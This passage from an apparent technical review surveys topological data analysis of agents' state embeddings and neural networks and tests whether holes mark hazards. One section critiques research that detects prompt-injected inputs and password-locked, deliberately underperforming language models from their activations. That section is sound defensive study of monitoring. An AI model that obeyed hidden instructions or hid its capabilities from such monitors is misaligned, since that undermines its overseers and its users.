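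So far the loop has been in the true state space. An agent's encoder can stretch or shrink distances many times over, so a limit on the absolute change in distance is little help in comparing states with their embeddings. A limit on the ratio of embedded to original distances is more useful, and the argument of Chazal and colleagues adapts to it easily.

Suppose that any two states at distance d have embeddings between d/L and Ld apart. Take a loop in the state space that is born at scale b and dies at scale e.

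1. States within b of each other have embeddings within Lb, so the embeddings contain a copy of the loop by scale Lb.
2. If triangles fill the copy at scale s, the corners of those triangles come from states within Ls of each other. The same triangles therefore fill the original loop at scale Ls.
3. Nothing fills the original loop before e, so s must be at least e/L.

The loop in the embeddings therefore lasts at least from Lb to e/L. The loop survives if this range has positive length, which happens when e/b, the ratio of its death to its birth, exceeds L². For the ring of 16 cells the ratio is 4, so the loop survives any encoder with L below 2. With L = 1.5, it lasts at least from 1.5 to 2.67. The 16 short bars of the full grid have a ratio of only 1.41, so they are guaranteed to survive only if L is below about 1.19.

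Multiplying every embedding by the same number doesn't affect whether the long bar survives, so the relevant quantity is the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest, which equals L² after the best rescaling. The earlier encoder that shrinks only the y-coordinates, to a quarter of their length, has a ratio of 4. This is exactly the limit for the ring, and the long bar vanishes, so the limit can't be loosened.

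An encoder that merges states has no such bound, because two different states with the same embedding have a stretch of zero between them, which no finite L allows. For example, if the encoder records how far a cell is from the middle column but not which side it is on, the ring folds into a C and the loop disappears at every scale. Merging can also create a hole. If the two ends of a long, straight corridor look the same to the agent but the places in between look different, the corridor's embeddings can form a ring.

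In a gridworld, an analyst can calculate L by comparing the distance between states with the distance between their embeddings for every recorded pair. But this requires knowing the true positions, and the analyst could calculate the holes directly from those. When the true state is unknown, the analyst can't calculate L, so a hole in the embeddings isn't enough to show that the environment has one.

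### Noise in many dimensions

The stability theorem's guarantee depends on how far each point moves in total. State embeddings often have hundreds of coordinates, so small noise in each one can add up to a large movement.

Damrich and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 1,000 points on a circle of radius 1. They placed the circle in spaces of up to 50 dimensions and added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. With σ = 0.25 and 50 dimensions, the noise moves each point by about 0.25 × √50, or 1.77. Under the stability theorem, the ends of a bar can then move by up to about 3.5, which is about twice the length of the circle's bar.

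On average, noise in d dimensions adds 2σ²d to the squared distance between two points, whether they are neighbours or on opposite sides of the circle. For σ = 0.25, this gives the following typical distances.

| Dimensions | Between close neighbours | Between opposite points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.06 | 4.12 |
| 20 | 1.58 | 2.55 | 1.61 |
| 50 | 2.50 | 3.20 | 1.28 |
| 500 | 7.91 | 8.15 | 1.03 |

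In two dimensions, noise distorts the measured shape by pushing a few points into the middle of the circle, as a stray state does. In 50 dimensions, the middle stays empty, but noise makes all the distances between points so similar that the circle closes only shortly before triangles fill it.

Damrich and colleagues scored each method by the relative gap between the longest bar and the next longest, (p₁ − p₂)/p₁, so a single clear loop scores close to 1. They set the score to zero if no bar's death was at least 1.25 times its birth. In 50 dimensions, the score for Euclidean distance fell to zero at σ ≈ 0.2. With σ fixed at 0.25, no persistent loop remained above about 30 dimensions. Distance-to-measure did worse, failing at σ ≈ 0.15. Its designers meant it for data with outliers, but here every point is noisy.

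*Curse of dimensionality on persistence diagrams* (Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the number of points is fixed and every coordinate has independent noise of variance ν, the bars of the noisy cloud don't converge to the true ones as the number of dimensions d grows. All pairs of points end up about √(2νd) apart, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so every simplex enters at nearly the same scale. Any bars for loops drift to ever larger scales while their lengths stay bounded. For Čech complexes, the bottleneck distance between the noisy and true diagrams even grows without limit. An agent's recordings often have more states than dimensions, which this theory doesn't cover, but Damrich and colleagues failed to detect their loop even with 20 times as many points as dimensions.

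A trained network usually produces the same activations each time it receives the same input, so its embeddings may contain no random noise. But anything the network encodes besides the structure of interest could have a similar effect to noise. If position in a maze accounts for two directions of variation, and textures, timers and past actions account for another hundred, the distances between embeddings will mostly reflect those other features. Neither team tested a reinforcement learning agent, so how serious this problem is for state embeddings is still unknown.

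The repair that worked best for Damrich and colleagues was to link nearest neighbours and measure distances with random walks along the links. This works because noise disturbs the sizes of distances more than their order, so a point's nearest neighbours in the noisy cloud are still mostly near it on the circle. One random-walk distance, effective resistance, reflects the length of a walker's round trip between two points. The other, diffusion distance, compares where two walkers starting from those points are likely to be after t steps. The length of the shortest route along the links works much less well, because a single false link across the circle creates a shortcut.

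Effective resistance needs a correction in large point clouds. Without it, the value for points i and j approaches 1/kᵢ + 1/kⱼ, where kᵢ is the number of links at point i. This limit carries almost no information about the overall shape. The corrected value equals a weighted sum of squared diffusion distances over all but the shortest walks.

Effective resistance and diffusion distance both found the circle in 50 dimensions at noise levels where Euclidean distance failed. In further tests, they failed only at more than ten times as many dimensions as Euclidean distance did. On gene-activity data from malaria parasites, where biologists expect two cycles, they found both with a score above 0.9, while the standard distance for these data found neither correctly. On a torus sampled with 1,000 points, effective resistance only matched Euclidean distance and diffusion distance did poorly, but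 denser sampling fixed this.

These comparisons used the best settings for each method on each dataset, which the team could identify only because it knew the right answer. This is less of a concern because the spectral methods, which use random-walk distances of this kind, were not very sensitive to their settings. But the team has not proved that these methods overcome high-dimensional noise, and it tested them only on data whose topology was already known.

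Hiraoka and colleagues propose a different repair, normalised principal component analysis, which projects the cloud onto the few directions in which it varies most and rescales each of them. They prove that the bars then stay within a bounded distance of the true ones, but a bounded error can still be large, and their proof shows that the bars of the projected cloud approach those of projected pure noise. The analyst must also know how many dimensions the real structure occupies. When Damrich and colleagues tried the method, rescaling gave no consistent benefit, and keeping too many or too few directions hurt the results.

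### What convergence means for a Mapper graph

Mapper's guarantees compare its output with a Reeb graph. To build a Reeb graph from a continuous space and a lens, we group the points by lens value and shrink each connected piece of each group to a single point. For a circle with the horizontal coordinate as the lens, every value between the two ends gives two separate points, so the Reeb graph is a loop.

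*Structure and Stability of the 1-Dimensional Mapper* (Carrière and Oudot, 2015) shows which parts of the Reeb graph a given set of intervals preserves. On a continuous space, the loops and branches of the Mapper graph are a subset of those in the Reeb graph, and the endpoints of the intervals determine which ones are missing. A feature whose range of lens values only just meets the conditions for survival can disappear after a tiny change to the lens or the intervals. The paper also analyses a variant that draws a separate edge for each separate piece of an overlap. With the intervals [0,2] and [2,4], ordinary Mapper misses the loop in the ring of 16 cells, but the variant keeps it by drawing two edges between the two nodes.

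For a finite sample, Carrière and colleagues prove that the distance between the features of the two graphs is at most

r + 2ω(δ),

where r is the length of the intervals, δ is the distance within which the clustering rule links points, and ω(δ) is the most that the lens can change between points δ apart. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The sample must be dense enough that every point of the space is within δ/4 of a sampled point.
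- The lens must change by less than the overlap between neighbouring intervals across any link.
- The space must be smooth, and δ must be at most a quarter of its reach, the distance within which every nearby point has a unique closest point on the space. (A similar limit applies to how far the space stays convex.)

For a circle 4 units across, the reach is 2, so δ can be at most 0.5 and every point of the circle must be within 0.125 of a recorded state. That takes at least 51 evenly spaced states. The theorem doesn't apply to the square ring of border cells, however many states are recorded, because the ring's corners give it a reach of zero. It doesn't apply to a room with a corridor attached either, because the corners at the junction also reduce the reach to zero. The theorem therefore excludes some of the places that matter most in a search for bottlenecks.

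In *Gromov-Wasserstein bound between Reeb and Mapper graphs*, Oulhaj, Carrière and Michel (2025) add information about how many points each part of the graph contains. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance compares two shapes by finding the way of moving the mass of one onto the other that least changes the distances between points. For n independent points on a smooth d-dimensional space, they show that the expected distance between the Reeb and Mapper graphs shrinks at least as fast as a constant times n^(−ν/(d+α)), where α is any positive number and ν is at most ½. The number of intervals must grow roughly as n^(1/(d+α)). With ν = ½ and α close to zero, halving the bound takes about 16 times as many points when d is 2, and about a million times as many when d is 10.

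This distance weights each part of the graph by its mass, so a rarely visited loop contributes very little to it. The Mapper graph could therefore be close to the Reeb graph by this measure and still lack a loop around a region the agent seldom approaches.

These theorems describe a series of graphs whose intervals become shorter as the sample grows. An analyst usually has one sample and one graph, and doesn't know the reach of the space or how the agent's visits are distributed. Convergence therefore doesn't show that this graph is close to its limit. Carrière and colleagues illustrate the danger with a crater-shaped dataset, where features appear and vanish as the settings change.

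The analyst can also choose settings from the data. They fix the overlap at between a third and a half of an interval, take a large random subsample, and set δ to the largest distance from any recorded point to the subsample. The interval length then depends on how much the lens changes across links of that length. For independent points and large samples, the error is nearly as small as any method can achieve. The analyst can then put a confidence band around the features and treat those inside it as possible artefacts. This is much better than choosing settings by eye, but the points in an agent's trajectories are correlated, not independent as the method assumes.

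Uneven sampling causes a further problem. Ruscitti and McInnes (2024), in *Improving Mapper's Robustness by Varying Resolution According to Lens-Space Density*, found that when the density of points varies widely, small changes in the interval length can alter the graph considerably. Intervals short enough for the dense regions break up the sparse ones, while longer intervals merge separate features in the dense regions. Their version of Mapper adjusts the width of its groups to the local density, and they prove that it still converges. It might suit agents, which visit the states near the start of an episode far more often than most.

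Even with perfect convergence, Mapper recovers only the Reeb graph of the chosen lens. If the lens is the distance to the nearest edge of the grid, the Reeb graph of the ring is a single point, and more data only brings Mapper closer to that point.

### Stable holes and dangerous ones

Cohen-Steiner and colleagues suggested that a feature's importance and its stability overlap and are perhaps the same thing, because the amount of change needed to remove a feature measures its importance. This is reasonable for describing a shape, but it can rank features in the wrong order when the goal is to find hazards.

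Suppose the only lava in the 5×5 grid is the centre cell and the agent visits the other 24. The hole around the lava gives a bar from 1 to 2. If a harmless block of furniture fills all nine inner cells instead, the agent visits the 16 border cells and the hole gives a bar from 1 to 4. If every state then moves by up to 0.1, the stability theorem guarantees a persistence of at least 0.6 for the lava hole and 2.6 for the furniture hole, so the harmless hole is the more stable of the two.

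## What have these tools found in other neural networks?

A hole or branch can be stable without meaning anything, and researchers have mostly looked for meaningful ones in image classifiers and language models, where it is easier to check what the network has learned than in an agent. According to the survey by Ballester and colleagues, most of this research analyses hidden and output neurons, while smaller groups of papers deal with a network's architecture, its input and output spaces, or its training. The studies below analysed a network's hidden layers, its weights, or a separate model fitted to its activations, and none of them recorded an agent acting in an environment.

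### How layers change the shape of data

In *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) followed whole classes of data through a network's layers. They ran more than 10,000 experiments on two-class data, using networks that classified their training data perfectly and made almost no errors on new points. At each layer, they estimated the Betti numbers of each class, where β₀ counts its connected pieces and β₁ counts its loops. Unlike a set of bars, Betti numbers describe the data at a single scale, which the analyst has to choose.

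In one experiment, the data filled a square, with five separate disks forming the red class and the rest of the square forming the green class. In a network with three neurons in each layer, the number of red pieces from layer 2 to layer 8 was 5, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1, 1. Across the experiments, each class nearly always ended as a single piece with no holes.

The merging depends on the activation function, the non-linear step in each layer. A layer with the common ReLU function computes max(Ax + b, 0), coordinate by coordinate, so it merges all inputs for which every coordinate of Ax + b is negative into one point. The smooth function tanh is one-to-one, so in exact arithmetic a tanh layer can't change the topology unless the matrix A merges points. Real tanh networks can still change it because computers round numbers. At the lowest precision that Naitzat and colleagues discuss, tanh of any input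 above about 3.5 rounds to exactly 1. Even so, ReLU networks simplified the data in fewer layers. The early layers mostly moved and bent the data, and most of the topological change came later.

This result complicates the idea that hazards leave holes. Suppose the red disks are lava and the green area is safe floor, which has five holes, one around each patch of lava. The result suggests that a network that learned to tell floor from lava perfectly would usually end with a safe region that had no holes. The holes could therefore be missing from the late layers because the network had learned the hazard well. An agent's training differs from this in many ways, and nobody has repeated the experiment with an agent, but the result is a reason to examine early layers as well as the last hidden layer.

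Paluzo-Hidalgo's method tracks topological features from layer to layer, so unlike Betti numbers, it shows which pieces merged. He used it to find redundant layers in small networks, including some trained on medical data. According to Fay and colleagues, Gardinazzi and colleagues tracked features in language models in a similar way and used the similarity between layers to decide which layers to remove.

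### Branches in an image classifier

In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) explored activations whose shape was not known in advance, unlike the simulated data Naitzat and colleagues used. They passed 300,000 photographs, 300 from each of 1,000 categories, through an image classifier called InceptionV1. From each photograph they kept the activation vector for one randomly chosen patch, which gave clouds of 300,000 points with 256 or more dimensions. They then ran Mapper on nine layers, with the length of the activation vector as the lens and 70 intervals. Using three different overlaps and two ways of setting the clustering distance, they produced six graphs per layer, or 54 in total.

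In one middle layer, a node of 381 activations led into two branches. Its three most common categories were rugby balls, Indian elephants and wigs, which seem to have little in common. The patches along one branch mostly showed animals' legs, while those along the other mostly showed human faces, even where the category had nothing to do with people. Photographs of rugby players and elephants contain both kinds of feature, which would explain why they were in the node where the branches met.

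Rathore and colleagues checked this fork in two ways. They marked its activations in pictures made with t-SNE and UMAP, two popular methods for drawing high-dimensional points on a flat page, and found them scattered everywhere. They also projected about 86,000 neighbouring activations onto their main directions of variation, and the points from the fork formed clusters separate from their neighbours. They concluded that the fork was not spurious. The clustering is weaker evidence than it seems, because Mapper builds its nodes from points that lie close together, and such points are likely to cluster in other views too.

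The graphs of a second network, trained on small images in ten categories, had forks that matched the labels. In the last layer, a node with both horses and deer split into a branch of each, more clearly than in any earlier layer. Frogs and cats also split in the last layer, but that graph used different settings (100 intervals with 40% overlap, compared with 40 intervals with 20% overlap for horses and deer). People who can browse many graphs and change the settings between examples will find some striking forks. To judge how surprising these are, one would need to know how many equally striking forks appear in data with no such structure, such as random points with the same spread.

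The team also found loops, including one of six nodes that passed through the fur, ears, eyes and noses of dogs and foxes. The evidence that this loop follows the parts of an animal rests on a person's interpretation of synthetic images that summarise each node. An agent's embeddings would be easier to interpret, since each comes from a recorded state that an analyst can look up.

### Maps of sparse-autoencoder features

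A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate them by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many of them respond to a recognisable word or idea. The dictionary doesn't show which features are related.

*Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, used a variant of Mapper to graph features of the small language model GPT-2. It compared the features by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors. One stretch of the graph ran through three groups of features. The first group responded to phrases such as "attributed to" and "associated with", the second to "connect", "link" and "belong", and the third to "in conjunction with" and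 "according to". The post interprets this as a progression from conceptual relationships to more explicit ones.

Each point in this cloud is a feature, not an input, so a loop in the graph would mean that each feature in a series resembles the next and the last resembles the first. It would not mean that the model's activations form a loop or, in an agent, that the visited states surround anything. Loops of features and loops of activations can be related, though. The post mentions earlier work that found circles of features for the days of the week and the months of the year. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* describes a sparse autoencoder trained on artificial data containing doughnuts, spheres and Möbius strips. No single feature captured a whole curved shape, but groups of features could reconstruct one. Someone using a sparse autoencoder to look for a ring of states would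 therefore have to find the right group of features first.

The main argument for Mapper here is that two-dimensional projections can mislead. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025) points out that UMAP compresses thousands of dimensions into two, so it can separate similar features and group dissimilar ones. The paper's alternative builds on Ball Mapper, which works in the original high-dimensional space.

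Evidence that these maps help is still informal. A notebook released after the GPT-2 post compares the features' weights instead of their activity on text, and produces somewhat different graphs. This comparison revealed a large group of features that respond to the previous token, most of which had wrong automatic labels. *Cross Layer Transcoders for the Qwen3 LLM Family* applies topological tools to features from newer models and calls the benefit anecdotal. *Feature Geometry Topology and Holonomy in Wide Data* raises the further problem that a group of features may change its meaning from one part of the map to another.

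### The shape of the weights

The clearest loop in any of these studies comes from weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay the same whatever the input. The GPT-2 post also describes Mapper graphs of VGG16, an image classifier, in which each point was one neuron's vector of weights. The analysis kept only vectors in dense regions. In the first two layers, the graph was a circle of neurons that detect gradual changes from dark to light. A circle makes sense because such a change can point in any direction, and a full turn brings it back to where it started. Later layers added detectors for lines, crossings and bullseyes.

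Other researchers have tried to reduce the weights to a single number. The best-known attempt is neural persistence, which Rieck and colleagues introduced in 2019. It takes the size of each weight, ignoring its sign, and divides by the largest in the network, so that every weight w is between 0 and 1. A layer with n inputs and m outputs then becomes a graph with n + m nodes and one edge per weight. Go through the edges from strongest to weakest and keep an edge only if it joins two pieces that are still separate. The edges that remain form the maximum spanning tree, and

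NP = √(1 + Σ(1 − w)²),

where the sum runs over the edges of the tree. Dividing by √(n + m − 1) makes layers of different sizes comparable, and the network's score is the average over its layers. This is H0 again, with strong weights in place of short distances.

Suppose a layer has three inputs and three outputs, with four weights of 1 and five of 0. If the four strong weights connect two inputs to two outputs, one of them is redundant, so the tree contains three strong edges and two weak ones. The normalised score is √(3/5), or 0.77. If none of the strong weights is redundant, the tree contains four strong edges and one weak one, and the score is √(2/5), or 0.63. Both layers contain the same weights, so the scores differ only because of how the weights are arranged.

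Rieck and colleagues used neural persistence to decide when to stop training a network without setting aside data to test it. In *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (2023), Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues tested whether the measure depends on how the weights are arranged. They trained 1,440 networks with two to four layers on three sets of small images, then shuffled the weights within each layer. Shuffling destroys the arrangement but leaves the variance of the weights unchanged, so neural persistence should change if it measures structure.

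Shuffling the weights changed the score a great deal for linear classifiers, which have only one layer. For deep networks, Girrbach and colleagues ran 216 statistical tests, one for each combination of dataset, architecture and layer. Shuffling made a detectable difference in 60 of the 72 tests on first layers, but in none of the 144 tests on later layers. The changes in later layers were mostly below 0.02, about as much as the score varies between training runs. That left the variance of the weights as the explanation, and the score was roughly linear in its logarithm. When they used the variance to decide when to stop training, training stopped two epochs (passes through the data) later on average and test accuracy was slightly better.

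They then designed a replacement, deep graph persistence. It standardises the weights of each layer, scores each path through the network by its weakest connection, and links every input to every output using the score of the highest-scoring path between them. The new measure no longer depended on variance, but it was no better for deciding when to stop training.

The method was more useful after the team multiplied the weights by the activations from a particular input. The task was to detect corrupted batches of images. With batches of ten colour photographs, this version detected blacked-out pixels 26% of the time, compared with 16% for an older method based on neural persistence and 5% for the network's output probabilities. All three almost always missed blurring.

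A score computed only from an agent's weights would be the same in every state, so it could at most help assess a checkpoint. The shuffling test applies to other topological scores too. If a score stays the same after shuffling destroys the structure it is supposed to measure, something simpler explains it.

### Normal and manipulated inputs to language models

Fay and colleagues compared the activations of six language models, with between 3.8 and 70 billion parameters, under normal and adversarial conditions. In the main experiment, some inputs contained retrieved text in which an attacker had hidden instructions. In another, two of the models had been fine-tuned to answer badly unless the prompt contained a password.

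For each of five layers, the team drew 64 random batches of 4,096 activations from the normal inputs and 64 from the adversarial ones. They summarised each batch with the 41 bar statistics described earlier and trained the logistic regression on 70% of the batches. The regression classified the other 30% without error at all five layers in all six models.

The differences also formed a pattern, which the paper calls topological compression. Clouds from inputs with hidden instructions had a higher mean H0 death and fewer loops, and those loops appeared at larger scales and lasted longer. But one part of the pattern reversed in the last layer of two models, and the number of loops showed no consistent trend in the largest model. The figures below, for the last layer of three models, are the average for inputs with hidden instructions minus the average for clean ones.

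| Model | Birth of loops | Persistence of loops | Number of loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 8B | +18.3 | +0.59 | −192 |
| Mistral 7B | +14.7 | +0.32 | −166 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | +1.0 | +0.04 | +136 |

The pattern was less consistent in the models with passwords. In Mistral 7B, the effect of mean H0 death on the classification changed direction between layers, and in the last layer loops appeared much later in the normal condition than in the adversarial one. The classifier was still perfectly accurate, but it can use any difference present in a given layer, so its accuracy isn't evidence that the same signature appears everywhere.

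### Testing the perfect score

The method's perfect accuracy in six models gives little indication of how well it would detect a single attack.

The topological classifier classified batches of 4,096 activations, while the linear classifiers used for comparison classified single activations. In the first layer of Mistral 7B, logistic regression was right 87% of the time and linear discriminant analysis 99.5% of the time. From layer 8 onwards, every linear method applied to the raw activations reached at least 99.5%. Logistic regression could also classify a whole batch by majority vote. If its errors were independent and equally common in both classes, a vote among 25 activations would be wrong less than once in 100,000 batches. The topological method therefore has no demonstrated advantage in accuracy. Fay and colleagues describe it as complementary to linear methods and say that they care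 more about explaining the difference between the classes than about predicting it.

Large batches also help less than the figure of 4,096 suggests. In the middle and last layers of Mistral 7B, batches of 100 were enough for perfect accuracy. But every batch was entirely normal or entirely adversarial. Someone monitoring a deployed model would more likely face a few attacks among thousands of ordinary inputs, and an agent's recordings would contain a few dangerous states among many safe ones. The classifier was not designed for such mixtures. It is also slow, taking about 37 seconds on a powerful graphics processor to compute the bars of one batch.

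A more serious problem is that the training and test batches shared activations. The dataset had a little over 62,000 examples, but 64 batches of 4,096 require 262,144 draws for each class. About 45 of the 64 batches in each class went into training. Even if all 62,000 examples belonged to one class, about 95% of the activations in a typical test batch would also have appeared in the training batches. The password experiment started from only 3,347 questions, so a batch of 4,096 would have to contain repeats.

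The perfect score therefore shows that two particular collections of activations have different shapes, but it doesn't estimate how often the classifier would be right about new prompts. Estimating that would require splitting the prompts into training and test sets before drawing batches from each. Another useful control would be to run the same procedure on two random halves of the normal inputs, where the classifier should do no better than chance. The team ran a control like this for a different measure, but not for this classifier.

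It is also unclear what the classifier detects. Mean H0 death was the most important statistic in every layer of Mistral 7B. It is the average link length in the minimum spanning tree, so for batches of equal size it mostly measures how far apart neighbouring points are. The average distance to the nearest neighbour might work just as well, but the comparison did not include it. Fay and colleagues argue that loops could still be important because the loop statistics are strongly correlated with mean H0 death. That is fair, but the same correlation means that the loop statistics may add little to mean H0 death.

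The figures for the last layer suggest that spread explains much, but not all, of the difference between the clouds. In LLaMA3 8B, loops appeared 18.3 later but lasted only 0.59 longer. Enlarging a cloud would raise both numbers but leave the number of loops unchanged, and there were 192 fewer loops.

The paper's test on new attacks is less convincing. Attackers in a public competition had written some of these to evade an existing detector based on activations. In the one model and layer tested, the clean cloud had 12 loops and the attack cloud four, which Fay and colleagues take as evidence that the signature is robust. But the clean cloud had 64 H0 bars and the attack cloud 50. Each H0 bar starts from one point, so the clouds differed in size, and fewer points usually mean fewer loops. Mean H0 death, the leading statistic in the main experiment, fell from 55.4 to 51.7, the opposite direction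 from that experiment. Fay and colleagues attribute this to a few attack inputs with nearly identical activations and prefer the median, which rose.

Two other analyses in the paper are closer to what a detector for agents would need, because they measure each input separately. One plots every neuron as a point whose coordinates are its activations in two consecutive layers, so a single prompt produces a cloud of points. In Mistral 7B, the total persistence of the loops was higher for clean prompts in the early layers, but from about layer 12 it was higher for prompts with hidden instructions. The difference disappeared when the team shuffled the neurons, so this measure passed the kind of test that neural persistence failed. But the paper compares only averages over 1,000 prompts of each kind, so it doesn't show how well the measure separates individual prompts.

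The other analysis takes the 30 nearest neighbours of each activation and compares the variation along their main direction with the variation in all other directions. Around the middle layers, neighbourhoods spread in more directions when the model obeyed or ignored the hidden instructions than when it refused them. Unlike the batch classifier, this analysis connects the shape of the activations to what the model did. But the team chose 30 neighbours because that number gave the largest difference between clean and adversarial inputs, so the size of the effect is probably exaggerated.

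### Differences between trained models

Two agents trained the same way from different random starting weights can behave alike but organise their embeddings differently. A detector built on one agent would be of little use if it failed on others.

Encouragingly, Naitzat and colleagues report that, for a fixed dataset and architecture, the topology changed from layer to layer in a similar way in every training run. But their networks all performed the same task almost perfectly, which leaves less room for differences. Neural persistence also varied little between runs, though for deep networks this mostly means that the variance of the weights was similar.

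Wayland and colleagues studied a much wider range of models in their "multiverse" study. They trained autoencoders, which compress an image into a short vector and then reconstruct it. They used 720 configurations, combining three types of autoencoder, 24 settings for each type, five datasets and two training set sizes. For each configuration, they summarised the shape of the compressed vectors with a persistence landscape and measured the landscape's overall size.

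Models that performed about equally well often had landscapes of very different sizes. Models with larger landscapes tended to perform worse, but the relationship was loose. InfoVAE, one of the three types, was especially unpredictable because the effect of changing one setting depended heavily on the others. Settings that gave similar shapes on one dataset consistently did so on another for only one of the types.

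These results weaken any detector that treats an unusual shape as a sign of a fault, since a harmless change of settings can produce one. They don't show how much the shape varies between random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Wayland and colleagues list the seed among the choices that define a multiverse, but they varied settings such as the learning rate, batch size and data split, and did not isolate the seed. The seed may matter more for an agent than for an autoencoder, because changing it also changes which states the agent visits.

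Fay and colleagues didn't test transfer between models either, because they trained a new classifier for each model and layer. Their figures suggest that transfer would be difficult. A threshold on the birth of loops that suited the last layer of LLaMA3 8B, where the classes differed by 18.3, would be useless in Phi-3, where they differed by 1.0. A rule that treated fewer loops as a sign of an attack would be wrong for Phi-3's last layer, where attacks had more loops.

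## Do holes in the state space mark hazards?

The idea that hazards leave holes is easiest to test in the true state space, where no encoder can stretch distances or merge two states. If a hole there is weak evidence of danger, a hole in an agent's embeddings will usually be even weaker evidence.

### Four reasons for a hole

A hole in a set of visited states means only that the agent has gone all the way round a region without entering it. A wall may fill the region, the region may contain a hazard that the agent has learned to avoid, the agent may not have found the way in, or the recording may be too short. If an agent in the 5×5 gridworld has visited every cell except the centre, H1 has the same bars in all four cases, as the first row of this table shows.

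The next three rows are hazards that leave no hole at all. As before, the short bars reflect only the spacing of the grid.

| Situation | Cells visited | Short H1 bars (1 to 1.41) | Longer H1 bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre never entered, for any of the four reasons | 24 | 12 | 1 to 2 |
| Lava in one corner, always avoided | 24 | 15 | none |
| Lava along one whole side, always avoided | 20 | 12 | none |
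| Lava in the centre, entered at least once | 25 | 16 | none |
| No lava, every cell visited | 25 | 16 | none |

Lava that touches the edge of the map leaves a dent in the visited region, not a hole, because the agent can't walk all the way round it. Cliffs, kerbs and station platforms are hazards of this kind.

If the agent steps onto lava in the centre even once, the recorded state hides the hole, as the stray states discussed earlier do. Agents enter hazards most often early in training, so early recordings may contain no hole where the hazard is. The hole appears once the agent has learned to avoid the lava, when a warning is least useful.

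Holes also depend on how an agent moves. *TopoExplore* compares the paths of several programs that searched simulated houses for a target object. It counts a hole wherever positions on a path form a loop around floor that the path never touched. Among successful searches, a program that always walked to the nearest unexplored boundary left 0.52 holes per path, averaged over the middle half of the paths. A program that already knew the shortest route left none. The houses were no safer for the second program, which left no holes because it had no reason to walk in circles.

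### Testing a hole by trying to enter it

An agent can test what a hole means by trying to enter it. *TopoExplore* does this to find undiscovered rooms. It builds on Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of visited cells, repeatedly returns to one of them and explores from there with random actions. Go-Explore favours cells that it has seldom visited or that have unvisited neighbours, but this doesn't distinguish a blank wall from an unopened door, because neighbours are missing in both cases. *TopoExplore* adds one term to the score that decides which cell to return to.

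On a grid, each region of unvisited cells that visited cells surround is one H1 class. The visited cells that border it form its rim. The program gives each class a bonus in proportion to the region's inradius (the distance from its deepest point to its boundary) and divides the bonus among the rim cells. A cell's share is proportional to

(1 + u)^(−0.29),

where u is the number of times the program has already tried that cell for that class. After eight attempts the cell retires. When every cell on the rim has retired, the program labels the region sealed and stops spending the bonus on it. The total bonus grows with the archive, so the holes keep their share of attention as the number of visited cells increases.

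The label can be wrong. If each attempt at a real entrance has a one-in-four chance of success, as when a single random step must go the right way, eight attempts will all fail about 10% of the time. The paper proves that on finite grids the program eventually leaves only solid blocks as holes, but by then the agent has visited every cell it can reach.

The main test used 189 worlds from TopoGym, a collection of two-dimensional environments with rooms, solid blocks, mazes and bottlenecks. Each method had a million steps per world. *TopoExplore* found the goal in 167 worlds and Go-Explore in 152. Where both found it, *TopoExplore* needed a median of 126,000 steps and Go-Explore 186,000. *TopoExplore* was faster in 97 of these worlds and slower in 54. The two programs differ only in the added term, so this is good evidence that holes can guide exploration.

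In these runs, the bonus went only to cells beside free floor that the agent had already seen, so solid blocks never received any. The result is therefore not evidence that the program can tell rooms from blocks by trial.

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge was a harder test because there the program had to discover which holes it could enter. Within a single room, most holes surrounded solid blocks. Of 83,819 attempts that the bonus prompted on the first level, 1.9% got inside the region. The block holding a skull, an enemy that kills the player, drew the most attempts, but nothing distinguished the hole around it from the holes around plain blocks.

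The program did better when each room counted as a single cell. In 7 of 100 runs, the agent visited all four neighbours of a room before entering it. In five of the six cases involving the room where this happened most, the agent entered 186,000 to 853,000 frames sooner than in the matching run without the bonus. Such cases were too rare to change the score.

In Pitfall!, another Atari game, sparse sampling produced about 100 false holes per run. These were cells the agent hadn't reached yet, and 82 of them filled up during ordinary exploration. The paper considers ignoring small holes, but at this resolution the real rooms were as small as the false holes. It also reports that trusting holes more the longer they lasted failed, because false holes often lasted a long time too, until the agent happened to step on the missing cell.

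The game's actual hazards include crocodiles, rolling logs, tar pits and quicksand. The rooms are too narrow for the agent to walk around these hazards, just as it couldn't walk around lava along the edge of a map.

Trying to enter a hole wouldn't identify hazards even if it worked perfectly. An agent can step into lava, so the attempt succeeds and the hole fills, just as it would for a harmless room. Failed attempts distinguish walls from everything else, but they don't distinguish lava from undiscovered rooms. For that, the program must also record whether the agent died or lost reward inside, and anyone with such records could train a failure classifier on them directly. The trials are also practical only where failure does no lasting harm, as on Atari, where *TopoExplore* returns to a cell by restoring a saved copy of the game.

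All these results concern states or maps, not a network's hidden activations. The Atari cells come from the game's memory (the room, the position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, the keys held), and the house-searching program uses surface points from a depth camera.

### How a known hole can make a policy unsafe

In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) start from a known obstacle and examine how the hole it leaves in the state space affects the agent. A car approaching an obstacle in the middle of a road should steer left if it is on the left side of the road and right if it is on the right. If the steering angle is a continuous function of the car's position, the angle must be zero somewhere in between, and a car that starts there drives straight at the obstacle.

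Their proof tracks the set of states that the car can reach over time. If the best routes pass the obstacle on both sides, this set wraps around the hole that the obstacle makes in the state space and can't shrink to a point without crossing it, so no continuous policy can follow all of those routes. A continuous policy can still be safe by always passing on the same side, but some starting positions then require a longer detour. If the possible starting positions form a ring around the obstacle and the goal region has no such ring, however, every continuous policy fails from at least one start.

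Two standard algorithms with continuous policies looked safe in simulated tests from random starting positions, because the positions that lead to a crash occupy a tiny fraction of the road. When Zou and colleagues started the cars on the centre line and one centimetre to either side of it, the policies steered almost straight and crashed. A small mobile robot with a continuous policy also hit a box when it started in the middle, but not when it started at the sides. The remedy was a policy that proposes several steering angles and takes the one with the largest weight, so that its choice can jump from left to right.

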